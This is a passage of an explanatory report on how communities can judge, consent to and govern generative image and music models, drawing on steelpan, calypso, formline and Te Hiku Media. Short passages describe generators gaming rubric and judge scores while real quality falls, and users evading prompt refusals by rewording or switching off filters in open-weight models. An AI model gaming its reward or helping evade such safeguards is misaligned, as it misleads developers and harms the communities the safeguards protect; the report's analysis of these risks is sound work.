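The Community Scorer's lead over LLaVAScore is less certain. It did better in all three communities, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The p-values were 0.19, 0.08 and 0.03, and the threshold was about 0.017 because the researchers divided the usual 0.05 by three to account for making one comparison per community. A larger test might confirm the difference. The improvement over Phi-4 without fine-tuning was significant in all three communities, so a few hundred ratings did improve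 a model that could initially barely predict what the leads wanted.

### Whose standard does the scorer predict?

The scorer learns from the lead alone, and the test compares its scores with the lead's later ratings. A high τ would show that the scorer had learned the lead's judgement, but not that other members of the community agreed with it, because nobody else rated the pictures.

The Kenyan lead for visually impaired people also changed some ratings when scoring the same pictures again six months later. Agreement between the two rounds was 0.54, on a scale where 0 is chance, 1 is perfect and large differences count for more than small ones. The Community Scorer's agreement with the lead on new pictures was only 0.24, so it had room to improve even though the lead was inconsistent. Several ratings fell the second time because the lead noticed mistakes in the pictures, such as a blindfold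 or an implausible guide dog. The scorer had learned from the first round, when the lead was more lenient.

The researchers describe the lead's role as authority, Coyne's term for raters whose decisions count because of who they are. The term fits the lead reasonably well, since the organisation supported the lead and the members gave advice, but it is harder to apply to the model. A steel band that lets an arranger decide which pieces carry its name has not agreed to accept a program's guesses about what the arranger would decide. A developer who wants to rely on the arranger's authority should let the arranger overrule the score.

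To spare the leads distress, the researchers removed most of the worst pictures before anyone rated them, including sexual content, malformed bodies and people with dwarfism drawn as elves. The scorer therefore had few such pictures to learn from and may not recognise them. The musical equivalent might be a "calypso" with a mocking fake accent. The developer would need a separate filter for those songs, or a few well-supported volunteers willing to rate them.

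The subjects of these studies also differ from calypso. People have a personal stake in how a picture portrays them, but they may not have one in whether a chorus is well written. The mridangam is a musical instrument, but the nine criteria in its rubric cover only how it looks, so a picture could meet them all without showing whether an AI model can generate the drum's music.

### How well do machines judge music?

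No one appears to have published a Community Scorer for music, or a model judge whose rubric came from a musical tradition's practitioners. Researchers studying small traditions have mostly relied on people for the difficult questions. *Oral Tradition-Encoded NanyinHGNN* (2025) describes a generator for nanyin, a Chinese ensemble tradition. Five expert performers and researchers rated its output on four criteria specific to nanyin, including how natural the ornaments sounded and how well the four instruments worked together. In *Exploring LLMs for South Asian Music Understanding and Generation*, software checked whether written music was valid and stayed in the requested scale. Three people with formal training who knew the study's two Bengali song traditions judged genre and lyrics.

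*Evaluating AI Musical Creativity* (2026) doubts that rubrics transfer easily to audio. For each criterion, a developer must choose between using a model that can process audio and writing a formula that measures the sound. The paper also warns that training a generator on a rubric's total score may teach it to meet the criteria without making it more creative.

Automatic scores may agree more closely with experts when they are based on specific questions. *MIRA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took 100 requests based on those that users had sent to the music service Mureka. A language model drafted a rubric for each request, and one of three music experts revised it. Music Flamingo, an audio model specialised in music, then assessed songs by answering yes or no to each rubric item. Its answers had a τ of 0.53 with experts' ratings across 1,536 judgements, compared with 0.18 for CLAPScore,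 the audio counterpart of CLIPScore. But the rubrics describe what individual users wanted, not what a community values, so a song can score full marks for meeting a request for "calypso with palm trees and no politics".

Broader questions produce much worse results. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *What Do Audio-Language Judges of Generated Music Listen For?*, tested five open audio models on 2,748 generated clips that experts had rated. The models' scores for musical quality correlated with the experts' ratings at only 0.11 to 0.31, while a single expert's ratings correlated with the average of the others at 0.61. They also replaced clips with different ones made for the same request. Only two of the five models gave quality scores that clearly depended on which clip they were given, though all five did when rating how well a clip matched its request.

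When asked which of two clips was better, Music Flamingo chose whichever came second in 99% of pairs tested in both orders. Three of the other models also tended to favor one position regardless of the clip. Rewording the question changed most models' agreement with experts about as much as switching models did. A developer should therefore play each pair in both orders, try several wordings and prefer narrow questions about one clip. Larger commercial models may do better, but these tests didn't include them.

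A detailed rubric doesn't guarantee detailed judgements either. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Based Optimization for Text-to-Music Generation*, asked audio models to score clips on seven qualities, including melody, rhythm and structure. When Music Flamingo gave all seven scores at once, they were identical for more than 98% of clips. When the researchers trained a generator on these scores, Music Flamingo's ratings of its music rose, but three outside measures got worse. Asking about each quality separately avoided the identical scores. Zhang and colleagues found a similar limitation in SongEval, the aesthetic scorer that favours pop, whose five dimensions had correlations above 0.95 with one another. A developer who gave a model the Barbados mark sheet could easily get the same general impression repeated under each heading.

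Automatic scorers also differ in which genres they score highly. SongEval rates jazz above pop less often than people do, while the reward model in *CMI-RewardBench* tends to give high musicality scores to jazz, classical and pop, and lower ones to electronic and experimental music. A soca song might therefore score well on one and badly on the other for reasons unrelated to whether it is good soca.

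For simple properties, direct measurement works better than a model judge. Wang and colleagues trained a generator to follow requests for a particular tempo, key or set of instruments. When the reward came from a program that measured tempo, the tempo score doubled. Using an audio model's rubric scores as the reward produced only about a quarter of that gain, and it didn't help with key because the model couldn't tell whether a clip was in the requested key. Rubrics did improve general quality in other tests. In a small blind comparison, seven listeners preferred clips from the best rubric-trained generator in 36 of 52 judgements. But Wang and colleagues say that harmony, phrasing, originality and stylistic authenticity still lack well-tested automatic measures, and these qualities matter a great deal in steelpan and calypso.

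### A draft rubric for a steelpan arrangement

The table sketches a rubric for a generated piece in the style of a Panorama performance. The items are invented, and the bands would need to correct them. "No" marks the items that a machine could not reliably check, based on the evidence so far.

| Criterion | Could a machine check it? |
|---|---|
| The piece lasts about eight minutes | Yes |
| The tempo stays within the range the bands chose | Yes, with a program that tracks the beat |
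| The melody and harmony parts all sound like steelpans | Possibly, after training on pan recordings |
| Listeners can recognise the original song | Partly, though a heavily reworked tune could fool it |
| A player with two sticks could perform every part | From a written score, yes; from a mixed recording, no |
| The percussion section drives the band | No |
| The arranger develops a short idea across the piece | No |
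| The build-up makes the ending exciting | No |
| It sounds like this year's pan music | No |
| It offers something new that pannists would want to play | No |

The instrument check would need a new program, because the one Wang and colleagues used to reward instruments considered only guitar, piano, synthesizer, bass and drums, so it couldn't tell a steelpan from a marimba. This is a fairly ordinary engineering problem, since pannists could label enough recordings to train a better program, but nobody knows how to write a similar one to check for an exciting ending.

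If the developer trained only on criteria that a machine can check, the generator would learn to make eight-minute pieces at the right speed with no obvious faults. The developer should use those criteria to reject broken pieces and leave the last five to people. Criteria left blank shouldn't count as passes, so a piece that has met the five checked criteria out of ten shouldn't get full marks.

A Community Scorer could in principle learn about the last five lines from examples, including things that pannists recognise but can't put into words. But music takes longer to judge than pictures. Rating 300 eight-minute arrangements would take 40 hours of listening. Collecting 400 good examples would require nearly six years of performances, since only about 70 bands enter Panorama each year, and the oldest might already sound dated.

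A rejection from a scorer is also less informative than one from a rubric. An arranger who sees "fails: the tenor pan has a three-note chord" can fix the chord or argue that the rule is wrong, but she can't tell from a score of 2 out of 5 what to fix or dispute. It would help if the lead wrote a short comment with each low rating, though someone would then have to check that the model was rejecting pieces for the reasons the lead gave.

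### What an imperfect score is good for

The Community Scorers were more useful for filtering pictures than for ranking them, because rejecting a terrible picture is easier than choosing between two decent ones. The researchers kept only pictures that scored at least 4, then checked them against the leads' ratings. Phi-4 without fine-tuning had kept 95–100% of the bad pictures, while the Community Scorers kept 20–50% of the bad ones and 69–90% of the good ones.

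Even after filtering, most songs can still be bad if the generator rarely makes good ones. Suppose a filter keeps 80% of good songs and 35% of bad ones, which is about the middle of those ranges. If half of 100 generated calypsos are good, the filter keeps 40 good songs and about 18 bad ones, so 70% of what users hear is good. If only 10 are good, about the success rate for mridangam pictures, the filter keeps 8 good songs and about 32 bad ones. That doubles the share of good songs, but only to about 20%.

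The scorer would also reject one good song in five. It may reject unusual songs more often, because the 300 ratings used to train it probably cover few songs like them. A developer should regularly play some rejected songs to calypsonians to find out which good ones the scorer is missing.

Training a generator on the score is riskier than filtering with it, because the generator could learn the scorer's mistakes along with the lead's preferences. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* mentions reward models as a possible use but doesn't test one. In one of Wang and colleagues' longer runs, the judge's score kept rising after outside measures had begun to fall, so a developer watching only that score would have missed the decline.

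Calypsonians should therefore rate a new sample of the model's output at intervals during training, without seeing the automatic scores, and the developer should stop training when the calypsonians' ratings stop improving. Updating a soca scorer each season would be manageable, since one person could listen to 100 three-minute songs in five hours.

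## Whose consent is needed, and can a community refuse?

A calypsonian who rates songs for a developer will probably sign a form first. The form may let the developer keep her ratings and train a model on them. It gives the developer no rights in the recordings that the generator learned from, most of which belong to other people. It also does not show that other calypsonians agree with what the developer is doing.

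### Four permissions

A developer may need separate permission to train on existing works, collect ratings, generate new work in the style, and sell the result. The table shows whom the developer should ask in two cases, whether or not the law requires it.

| Permission | For calypso | For a painting of a clan's ancestral story |
|---|---|---|
| Train on existing works | The owners of each song and each recording | The artist and the story's custodians |
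| Collect ratings | Each rater | Each rater, and the custodians if her answers would reveal restricted knowledge |
| Generate in the style | No person or body can speak for the whole form | The custodians, if the output would show the story |
| Sell the result | Nobody, unless it copies someone's song or voice | The custodians, if the output shows the story |

A developer can have one of these permissions without the others. Suno's agreements with Warner Music and BMG may cover training on recordings those companies own, but a singer on them may have had no say, depending on her contract. A steel band might let a university train a model on its rehearsals to help new players learn their parts, and still object if someone sold the model's arrangements.

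By the time a company asks a steelpan player to compare two generated pieces, it has already done most of the model's training. If it used her band's recordings without asking, her ratings will improve a product she might have opposed. The company should therefore tell her, before she signs, what it trained the model on and what it will sell. She can then decide whether to help, although refusing won't remove the recordings from the model.

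### Free, prior and informed consent

The usual standard for collective permission to use Indigenous art is free, prior and informed consent. A people gives this consent through its own institutions, without pressure, before the use begins and knowing what the use involves. The standard appears in the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007.

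Article 11 of the Declaration covers the right to practise and revitalise cultural traditions, including designs, ceremonies and the visual and performing arts. If someone takes a people's cultural, intellectual, religious or spiritual property without free, prior and informed consent, or in breach of that people's laws and customs, the state must provide redress. Article 31 covers the right to "maintain, control, protect and develop" cultural heritage and traditional cultural expressions, along with the intellectual property in them. It doesn't mention consent, but a people that couldn't refuse a use of its heritage would have little control over that heritage.

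The Declaration is not a treaty, and the duties in these articles fall on states. British Columbia in 2019 and Canada in 2021 passed laws committing them to align their legislation with it, but a carver still can't rely on the Declaration alone to sue an American image company. Companies have a separate responsibility under the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Hannah McGlade, a Noongar woman and senior Indigenous fellow at the UN human rights office, invoked those principles against Adobe, whose stock library was selling AI-generated pictures of "Aborigines" with random markings on their skin (Charlton, 2025).

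If a company wants to train an image generator on the carved poles and boxes of a First Nation, the Nation's consent is free only if it can refuse without losing something it depends on, such as language software the company has promised it. The consent is prior only if the company asks before it collects the pictures. A company that has already scraped them can still negotiate over future use, but it can no longer get prior consent for the scraping.

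Informed consent is harder, because nobody can list in advance everything a generator will produce. The company can at least explain who will use the model, whether anyone will be able to download it, and whether the company could remove a design later. Where the company doesn't know, the Nation could agree to something smaller, such as a one-year trial on a closed service, and decide about the rest after seeing the results.

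Consultation doesn't meet this standard, because a company can hear the Nation's objections and train the model anyway. Even if the Nation agrees, the company also needs the agreement of each artist whose work it wants to use, since a living carver has rights in her own carving.

### Why this fits calypso badly

Calypso has composers, associations, a royalty-collecting society and a state that promotes it, but no Indigenous governing body that could consent on its behalf. Trinidad's Indigenous people, including the Santa Rosa First Peoples Community in Arima, have no special authority over calypso, which grew mainly out of the music of enslaved Africans and their descendants.

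The government of Trinidad and Tobago would be a poor choice to give consent, even though it is the only body that represents everyone in the country. Calypsonians make fun of governments for a living, and the current prime minister has already attacked them for it. If her government could grant or refuse permission to generate calypso, it might allow songs about beaches but refuse songs about ministers. It also has no authority over calypsonians in Montserrat, St Vincent or Barbados.

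The Trinbago Unified Calypsonians' Organisation or Pan Trinbago would be a better choice. Either could negotiate for its members but could not bind people who never joined. Pan Trinbago would have more to bargain with, because a developer would want recordings of its bands' performances.

Dunkley (2026), in *Protecting Soca, Calypso, and Carnival*, argues that these forms belong "morally and legally" to the people of Trinidad and Tobago, and that AI companies that use them without paying repeat an old pattern in which richer countries take the value of what colonised people make. That history is a good reason to ask Trinidadian musicians for consent and to pay them, but it doesn't establish who could consent for all of them. Dunkley's legal claim holds for particular songs but not for calypso as a style.

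### What the law protects

Copyright protects particular works. In Trinidad and Tobago, according to Dunkley, it covers songs, recordings, steelpan arrangements and costume designs, at least in principle. The country's Copyright Act also has a category for "works of mas", which are original productions for performance in which a costume or other adornment is the main element, even if words, music or dancing accompany it. A mas band could therefore object to a close copy of its production, but not to a new costume just because it has feathers and beads. Similarly, a calypsonian couldn't stop a stranger from writing a new song with a calypso rhythm and a rude verse about a minister.

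The law is less clear about training. Dunkley, whose company sells advice on AI to Caribbean businesses, thinks Trinidadian musicians have no clear way to challenge foreign companies that have trained on their songs. Dunkley suggests that musicians write a ban on AI training into every licence they sign, and that COTT, the royalty-collecting society, negotiate with AI companies for its members. Both ideas are sensible, but a contract clause binds only those who sign it. COTT could license the rights it manages, which would help with the first of the four permissions and perhaps bring in some money.

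Australia gives Indigenous communities slightly more. Indigenous Cultural and Intellectual Property (ICIP) covers a people's art, stories, languages and symbols. EconoTimes cites the government agency IP Australia as saying ICIP is not a legal right, though existing intellectual property law protects some parts of it. In 1998 the Federal Court heard a case about a textile company that had copied a painting by John Bulun Bulun, a Ganalbingu artist from Arnhem Land, onto fabric. The judge found that Bulun Bulun owed the Ganalbingu people a duty not to exploit the painting in ways that broke their law and custom, and to act against anyone who infringed his copyright. The judge did not accept that they owned the copyright jointly with the artist.

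By the same reasoning, an artist who licensed such a painting for AI training without the clan's approval might breach a duty to the clan, but the company's licence might still be valid. If the company's generator then made a new picture in the same style without copying a substantial part of any painting, copyright would probably give neither the artist nor the clan a remedy.

International law may eventually fill the gap. A committee of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency for patents and copyright, has discussed how to protect traditional cultural expressions, which include music, dance and designs, for about 25 years. It has produced draft texts but no treaty on them. The treaty that WIPO's members adopted in May 2024 requires patent applicants to disclose the origin of genetic resources and related traditional knowledge behind an invention, which doesn't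 help a steelpan player or a carver.

One dispute in WIPO's drafts is over who would hold the rights. Some countries want to limit them to Indigenous peoples and local communities, while others want to let states hold them too. Limiting the rights would suit formline, but steelpan players would have to show that they are a "local community". Letting states hold them would make steelpan easier to protect and would put a government in charge of it.

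### What Australia's parliamentary committee recommended

Australia's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence tabled its final report on 24 November 2026, with more than 40 recommendations. Recommendation 31, the main one on copyright, would have the government make it "easier and fairer" for creators and rights holders to get paid by companies that train large language models in Australia, with strong penalties for companies that don't comply (Bansal, 2026, *AI is learning from creators' work*). The committee also wanted companies to disclose more about their training data, and wanted protection against AI-generated likenesses of people.

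None of this is law. Bansal notes that the committee didn't explain how the payments would work, and that the government expects to have draft legislation in early 2027. The recommendation could also miss much of the problem because, read literally, it may not cover music and image generators, and it covers training in Australia. The committee had pointed out in October that companies were using Australian work to train models overseas without paying for it, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

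Payment is also different from permission. Bansal contrasts the committee's approach with that of Shine Lawyers, which began investigating a possible class action against several AI developers on 20 November. A payment scheme lets companies train on creators' work if they pay, whereas the class action would rest on the claim that they needed consent to train at all. The committee may have wanted both payment and consent. In *The certainty AI companies want is called a licence*, APRA AMCOS, Australia's main music rights organisation, welcomes the committee's finding that creators must keep control of their work.

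The government has moved back and forth on this. It had assured creators that it was not considering an exception to copyright for text and data mining, which would have let companies copy works for AI training without asking, as Copyright Agency's *Government response to Senate Adopting AI inquiry* (2026) records. In July 2026 the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that using Australian music or art without the artist's control was theft. By the autumn, rights holders were alarmed about weaker plans. In a letter to Albanese, the Digital Creators Coalition (2026) listed three that it understood the government to be considering:

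- Under statutory licensing, the law allows the use in return for payment, and the owner can't refuse.
- Under extended collective licensing, an organisation that represents many owners makes a deal that also covers owners who never joined.
- Under licensing quotas, companies would presumably have to reach a certain number of deals.

In October, the News/Media Alliance (2026) published another letter objecting that such plans would let companies take work without permission unless the owner opted out. The signatories represent large commercial publishers as well as artists, and they want to negotiate their own prices. But their objection to opting out applies more strongly to Indigenous communities.

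A clan may allow one of its members to paint a story but not want a machine to reproduce it. Under a statutory licence, an AI company could train on the painting and pay the artist, and the clan would have no veto. An opt-out register might not help either. The artist owns the copyright, so the clan may have no right to register the painting, and if the artist has died, the heirs may not know that the register exists. A scheme meant to respect ICIP would have to let custodians object even when somebody else owns the copyright.

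Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* covers the committee's proposal for paying creators but doesn't mention ICIP, which a short article for small firms might easily leave out. IF Magazine reported that an earlier Senate inquiry had already warned that AI tools were harvesting culturally sensitive Indigenous material without consent.

### The paradox of participation

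A community that can refuse still has to decide whether refusing is wise. In *Indigenous Futures in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Cardona-Rivera, Alladin and colleagues describe a "paradox of participation". An Indigenous community that wants a model to represent it well has to supply material about its life, values and beliefs, and then loses control over that material. If it supplies nothing, the model keeps producing the distortions it learned from other people's data.

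Beyond ownership of files, they want communities to keep "rhetorical sovereignty", a people's right to decide what it needs to communicate and how, and "technological sovereignty", control over the technologies it uses. A First Nation that gave a company 400 photographs of its poles might get more accurate pictures of poles, but it would no longer decide who makes those pictures or what appears next to them.

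The chapter is short and written for teachers, and its argument depends on the assumptions that sharing can't be undone and that outsiders will generate the art anyway. The first is mostly true of current models, because deleting the photographs from a company's servers doesn't remove what the model learned from them, and retraining without them is expensive. A contract could require the company to retrain, or limit the model to a single use, but the community would have to be able to check that the company complied. The second assumption is hard to dispute after the Adobe case, in which the sellers didn't need real designs to produce offensive ones.

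The choice may also be easier for communities if they share only some things. A carver could rate pictures as "formline" or "not formline" without supplying any photographs. These ratings would give away less than a library of images, though the company could still learn a lot from thousands of them. The community could keep crests and restricted stories out of the exercise.

Others would rather withhold their knowledge. Amber Craig, a Māori technologist, led a workshop on the subject at an Indigenous technology summit in November 2026. *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026) reports that she described information as a living *taonga* (treasure) that people should look after rather than own. Craig wants data to stay in Māori hands instead of going to companies that "don't care about us". The CARE and OCAP principles for Indigenous data have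 a similar aim. Māori, Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander musicians may already have lost part of this choice. *AI Music Scraping Sparks Fears for Indigenous Cultural Rights* (Husband, 2026) reports that Indigenous artists and intellectual property experts were alarmed in June about AI's use of Indigenous music.

Withholding work is also hard to sustain when each artist decides alone. Suppose 40 carvers would all prefer that no generator learned their tradition, and a company offers each a fee for photographs of their work. Any one carver might reason that if she refuses, the company will just pay someone else. If each has a 10% chance of accepting, independently of the others, the chance that all 40 refuse is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%. On average four would accept, and photographs of the carvings those four made over their careers may be enough to teach a model the style.

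A collective decision avoids this problem because it applies to all 40. This is a practical argument for free, prior and informed consent, in addition to the moral one. But the four carvers who wanted the money have to go without it, and a collective decision works only if the people's institutions can hold their members to it. Calypsonians have no way to enforce such a decision, so a company that wants their songs can always approach them one at a time.

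### A vote between two pictures can't record a refusal

Preference data make refusal even harder. Suppose a custodian is shown two generated pictures of a sacred design and asked which is better, but she thinks neither should exist. The developer records nothing if she closes the page, and if she picks the vaguer picture because it reveals less, the developer records a preference and the generator learns to make vague pictures of the design.

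This differs from a pannist's answer that neither of two arrangements is good. She might approve a third, so her answer is about quality. The custodian would reject a third picture too, and a more accurate one might offend her more.

A developer could let raters compare the pictures with a third option, declining the request. If 95 of 100 custodians prefer declining to a picture, declining scores ln(95/5), or 2.94 points, higher under the Bradley–Terry formula. If β is 0.1 and the generator was equally likely to decline or produce the picture before tuning, a perfectly tuned version would produce the picture less than once in a trillion requests.

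Pooling would reverse this result by treating the custodians' refusal as a minority preference. Suppose the developer adds 19,900 comparisons by outsiders, who prefer declining in 10% of them and want to see a picture in the other 90%. Declining now gets 95 + 1,990 votes out of 20,000, or 10.4%, and loses by 2.15 points. After the same tuning, the generator would almost never decline.

The developer should treat a refusal from someone with authority over a design as a rule outside the reward model, so that no number of votes can outweigh it. Custodians should also be able to refuse before the model makes a picture for people to vote on. The developer could ask them in words whether the model may depict the design at all.

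### What a refusal could do in practice

Angie Abdilla and colleagues, whose work Charlton discusses, call for "restrictive protocols", limits inside an AI system that keep out sacred and secret knowledge. Developers can build such limits in at least three ways.

| Method | What the community has to supply | What gets through | Does it survive if someone downloads the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude data | A list of works or sources to leave out | Copies from other sources; invented imitations | Yes, until someone trains the model further |
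| Decline prompts | Names of designs, stories or clans | Requests that describe a design without naming it | Not reliably |
| Filter outputs | Examples of what to block | Designs that the filter doesn't recognise | No |

Excluding data is the most thorough safeguard, because a generator is unlikely to reproduce a particular crest it wasn't trained on. But exclusion is difficult because photographs of carved poles appear in tourists' albums, museum catalogues and textbooks, often without the clan's name. A model trained on other formline could also accidentally combine its shapes into something close to a real crest.

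Declining prompts is easy and would stop most casual users. It would have blocked some of Adobe's pictures, which excluding data would not have done because their markings were meaningless. But a determined user can get around it by asking for "a black and red raven with ovals in its wings" instead of naming the Haida. The refusal also needs careful wording, because identifying the ceremony a design belongs to would reveal what the community wanted to protect.

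Filtering outputs can catch what the other methods miss, but it produces false alarms. Suppose a service makes a million pictures a day, and 100 of them show a restricted crest. A filter that catches 90% of those and wrongly blocks one in a thousand of the others would stop 90 crests and about 1,000 harmless pictures. Only about 8% of the blocked pictures would be restricted, and some of the rest would probably be legitimate formline. Building the filter might also require custodians to give the company pictures of the designs they want to keep from it.

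A community can refuse some uses and allow others. It could let a model identify its art for a museum visitor but not generate any, or allow pictures for school lessons but not for sale. It could also permit the general style but exclude crests. The company would have to enforce each condition. Conditions on what users do with a picture afterwards are the hardest to enforce, because the company can't see whether someone has printed it on a cushion.

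Calypso's practitioners have fewer options. Each songwriter can try to keep her own songs out of training, and any calypsonian can turn down rating work. An association could ask its members not to rate for a particular company until that company licensed their songs. This would put some pressure on a company that wanted to advertise authentic calypso. If the company didn't care about authenticity, the boycott would leave the model to be shaped by outsiders' taste.

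### Three objections to refusal

Members of a community disagree, and a refusal lets some of them decide for the others. The Yawanawa of the Amazon chose to work with a digital artist, but a neighbouring people might have said no. Within one people, a young artist may want to experiment with a generator that her elders reject. This is a stronger objection to banning a whole style than to banning one crest, because the artist already needed permission to use the crest before AI existed.

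A mistaken refusal is also easier to reverse than a mistaken agreement. If a First Nation refuses this year and changes its mind in 2028, the company can train then. But if it agrees this year and regrets it, the pictures are already in circulation and other companies may have trained on them. It therefore makes sense for a developer to wait on restricted designs while the community is still deciding. Calypso is different because anyone may write one, so disagreement among calypsonians isn't a reason to stop everyone. If a developer blocked calypso generation at the request of one Trinidadian association, the block would also bind Eddie Duberry in Montserrat, who builds his music on generated stems and has no vote in the association.

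The second objection is that people can get around a refusal by using open-weight models. Anyone can download such a model, switch off its filters and train it further, often with a few dozen pictures. A seller of fake Aboriginal art who can't use one service will use another. This limits what a refusal can achieve, but it still has some effect because most people use the most convenient service and won't install software to get a particular raven design. Online shops could also refuse to list the products, wherever the pictures came from. But a refusal will stop honest and lazy users more often than people who make money from imitations, whom communities complain about most.

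The last objection is that a block also stops insiders. A carver might want to try twenty arrangements of her own family's crest before carving one, and a generator that blocks all requests for crests would block hers too. The company could make exceptions for people with the right to use a design, but it would need to know who they are. It could keep a list of clan members and their rights, but many clans would not want to hand that over. Alternatively, the clan could issue its own credentials, but it would then have to settle every disputed case. Without either system, the carver would have to prove her right to the crest to a foreign company's support staff.

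## Who should hold the feedback and the models trained on it?

When a carver rates pictures for a developer, the developer usually stores her ratings. A good set of ratings can be used to train a model to score how convincing a formline design is, though few people would think of a column of numbers from 1 to 5 as part of their culture. A seller of fakes who got hold of that model could generate a thousand ravens, keep the ten with the highest scores and print them on cushions.

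Suppose a First Nation appoints the carver to rate 300 generated pictures, none of them showing a restricted crest, and a company fine-tunes a scorer on her ratings. On a five-point scale, 300 ratings can fit in about 87 bytes, less than a text message. Anyone with access could copy them in a second, and the Nation might never find out.

### OCAP and CARE

In *CARE Statement for Indigenous Data Sovereignty*, Leonard, Russo and colleagues (2023) describe Indigenous data sovereignty as a people's right to govern data about its members, lands and resources, including who collects and owns the data and how anyone uses them.

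First Nations in Canada developed the OCAP principles (ownership, control, access and possession) in the late 1990s. Ownership means that a community collectively owns information about itself, much as a person owns their personal information. Control covers every stage from collecting the data to destroying it. Access means that the community can see its data wherever it is held, and possession means that the community physically holds it. Possession matters because a contract could give the Nation ownership of the 300 ratings while the only copy sat on the company's server, and the Nation would then have to trust the company to respect its control.

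The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network, published the CARE principles in 2019 to complement the FAIR principles for scientific data (findable, accessible, interoperable, reusable). A research team following FAIR would make the ratings easy for other researchers to find and reuse. Under CARE, the team would also have to consider who benefits from sharing them and who agreed to it.

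The C in CARE stands for collective benefit, so paying the carver isn't enough. The Nation as a whole should gain something from the ratings. The company could share its income from the scorer, or let the Nation's schools use the scorer for free to weed out bad pictures.

Authority to control means the Nation decides what happens to the file and the scorer. If the company built the scorer to filter pictures for a museum and now wants to use it to tune a commercial generator, the company has to ask the Nation again.

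Responsibility falls on the company, which should report what it does with the ratings and help the Nation learn to run the scorer itself. Ethics covers possible harms, including those from later uses, and the Nation's view of them should carry weight. The cushions are one example, and another would be if the company went bankrupt and its creditors sold the scorer to someone the Nation has never met.

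The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's 2025 communiqué, *CARE Directs Us Home*, presents CARE as a minimum standard for all Indigenous data. A people's own rules come first, and a people without any can use CARE as a starting point. The alliance also wants institutions to apply CARE to data they have already collected, so a company couldn't exempt a ratings file because of its age.

The communiqué isn't law, and the Canadian legislation on the UN Declaration gives the Nation no easy way to make a company hand over a file. UBC Indigenous Initiatives' *AI Reflections* is therefore optimistic in describing Indigenous data sovereignty as enshrined in Canadian law through that legislation. For now, a contract would probably protect the Nation better.

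### Who may copy, sell or delete the ratings?

New Zealand's Far North District Council has a *Tangata Whenua Data Privacy & IP Agreement Template* that gives some idea of what to put in the contract. It treats cultural knowledge and map data as the exclusive intellectual property of the local Māori people, and restricts outsiders from using or keeping them. The table lists similar suggested rules for the 300 ratings and the scorer.

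| Action | Possible rule | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | The Nation keeps the master file and lends the company a copy for training | The company could secretly keep another copy |
| Reuse | The company asks again before each new purpose | A phrase like "improving our services" can cover almost anything |
| Sell | Nobody sells the file or the scorer without the Nation's agreement | A court may see them as assets if the company fails |
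| Withdraw | The carver can stop new uses of her ratings, and the Nation can end the whole agreement | The carver and the Nation may disagree |
| Delete | The company deletes the file, the scorer and anything it trained with the scorer | The Nation has to check that it did |

If the carver falls out with the Nation's council and wants her ratings back, CARE doesn't settle the dispute, because it mainly concerns the rights of peoples rather than individuals. The contract could let her remove her name and comments at any time but let the council keep her numerical ratings. She should know this before she rates anything.

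Deleting the file doesn't undo the training, because the scorer no longer uses the file. Suppose a very simple scorer averages ten ratings and gets 4.2. If the company deletes the ratings, it still has the 4.2. With an average, the company could at least remove one person's influence exactly. If her rating was 5, the other nine average (42 − 5) / 9, or about 4.11. In a neural network, each rating slightly changes a huge number of weights, and nobody can simply subtract those changes afterwards. The reliable way to remove her influence is to train the scorer again without her ratings.

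That is easy for a scorer but harder for the other models trained with it. The company may have used the scorer to rate 100,000 new pictures, trained a second scorer on those ratings and tuned a generator with both scorers. The carver's ratings aren't in the training data for the second scorer or the generator, but her taste has influenced both models.

If the company saved a copy of the generator from before tuning, it can remove ratings by tuning that copy without them. This costs much less than training a generator from the beginning, so feedback is easier to undo than training on the carvings themselves. But the company needs a record of which ratings went into which model, and it can't recall copies of a tuned generator it has already released for download.

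### Te Hiku Media's guardianship licence

Te Hiku Media has faced these problems with recordings of speech. This radio station and technology organisation in the far north of New Zealand belongs collectively to five iwi (tribes) and has recorded Māori speakers since 1990. In its own account, *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (2022), it calls itself the guardian of the recordings rather than their owner. Its Kaitiakitanga Licence, named after the Māori word for guardianship, puts the data and any tools made from them under Māori custom. Any benefit from the data has to go back to the people they came from.

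Te Hiku doesn't release the recordings openly. It values open-source technology but argues that most Māori lack the resources to benefit from it, so a free release would mainly help others. This is convincing for a large collection of speech, which a big company could turn into a product long before most iwi could. But researchers with no commercial plans also have to ask for access, and Te Hiku may refuse.

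The licence's terms vary by tool. People who upload recordings to Kaituhi, a transcription tool, remain the guardians of those recordings, but Te Hiku Media forbids them to use Kaituhi to build Māori data sets or language models. With Rongo, a pronunciation app, Te Hiku Media becomes the guardian of what users record and may train its own models on it. Rongo users therefore give up a good deal of control, but they give it to an organisation with obligations to Māori.

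A ban like Kaituhi's would be essential for the carver's scorer, because a company that could submit 10,000 pictures and keep the scores would have 33 times as many ratings as the carver gave. It could then train a copy of the scorer without seeing her file. The Nation could also limit how many pictures each customer submits.

The arrangement has produced good technology. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) reports that the error rate of Te Hiku's speech recogniser fell from 27% of words to 10%. Over that period the team redesigned the model and increased its training data from about 400 hours to 5,000.

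Te Hiku's language specialists can also stop a release. One new version made fewer errors overall and was better at following a change of speaker. But many native speakers in the region pronounce "wh" as "h", so "whakarongo" (to listen) sounds like "hakarongo". Earlier versions had spelled such words correctly, but the new one sometimes split them, turning "whakamua" (forward) into "haka mua", which is gibberish.

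The specialists insisted on a fix before release because the model was misrepresenting the speech of the people it was for. The team suspected that 930 hours of added English had trained the model to write "h" wherever the sound occurred. The team added about 90 hours of speech with regional variation and more than 500 hours of artificial bilingual speech, which solved the problem and lowered the error rate further. The specialists had also noticed that the model confused the tense markers "ko" and "kua", but they would have released it with that fault because the sentences were still grammatical.

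Here the people who judged the output had authority in Coyne's sense, because their judgment stood even if the average score improved. Steelpan could need the same protection, since a new generator might score higher overall while no longer reproducing the sound of small, unsponsored bands. Only someone with the power to delay the release could make the developer fix the problem.

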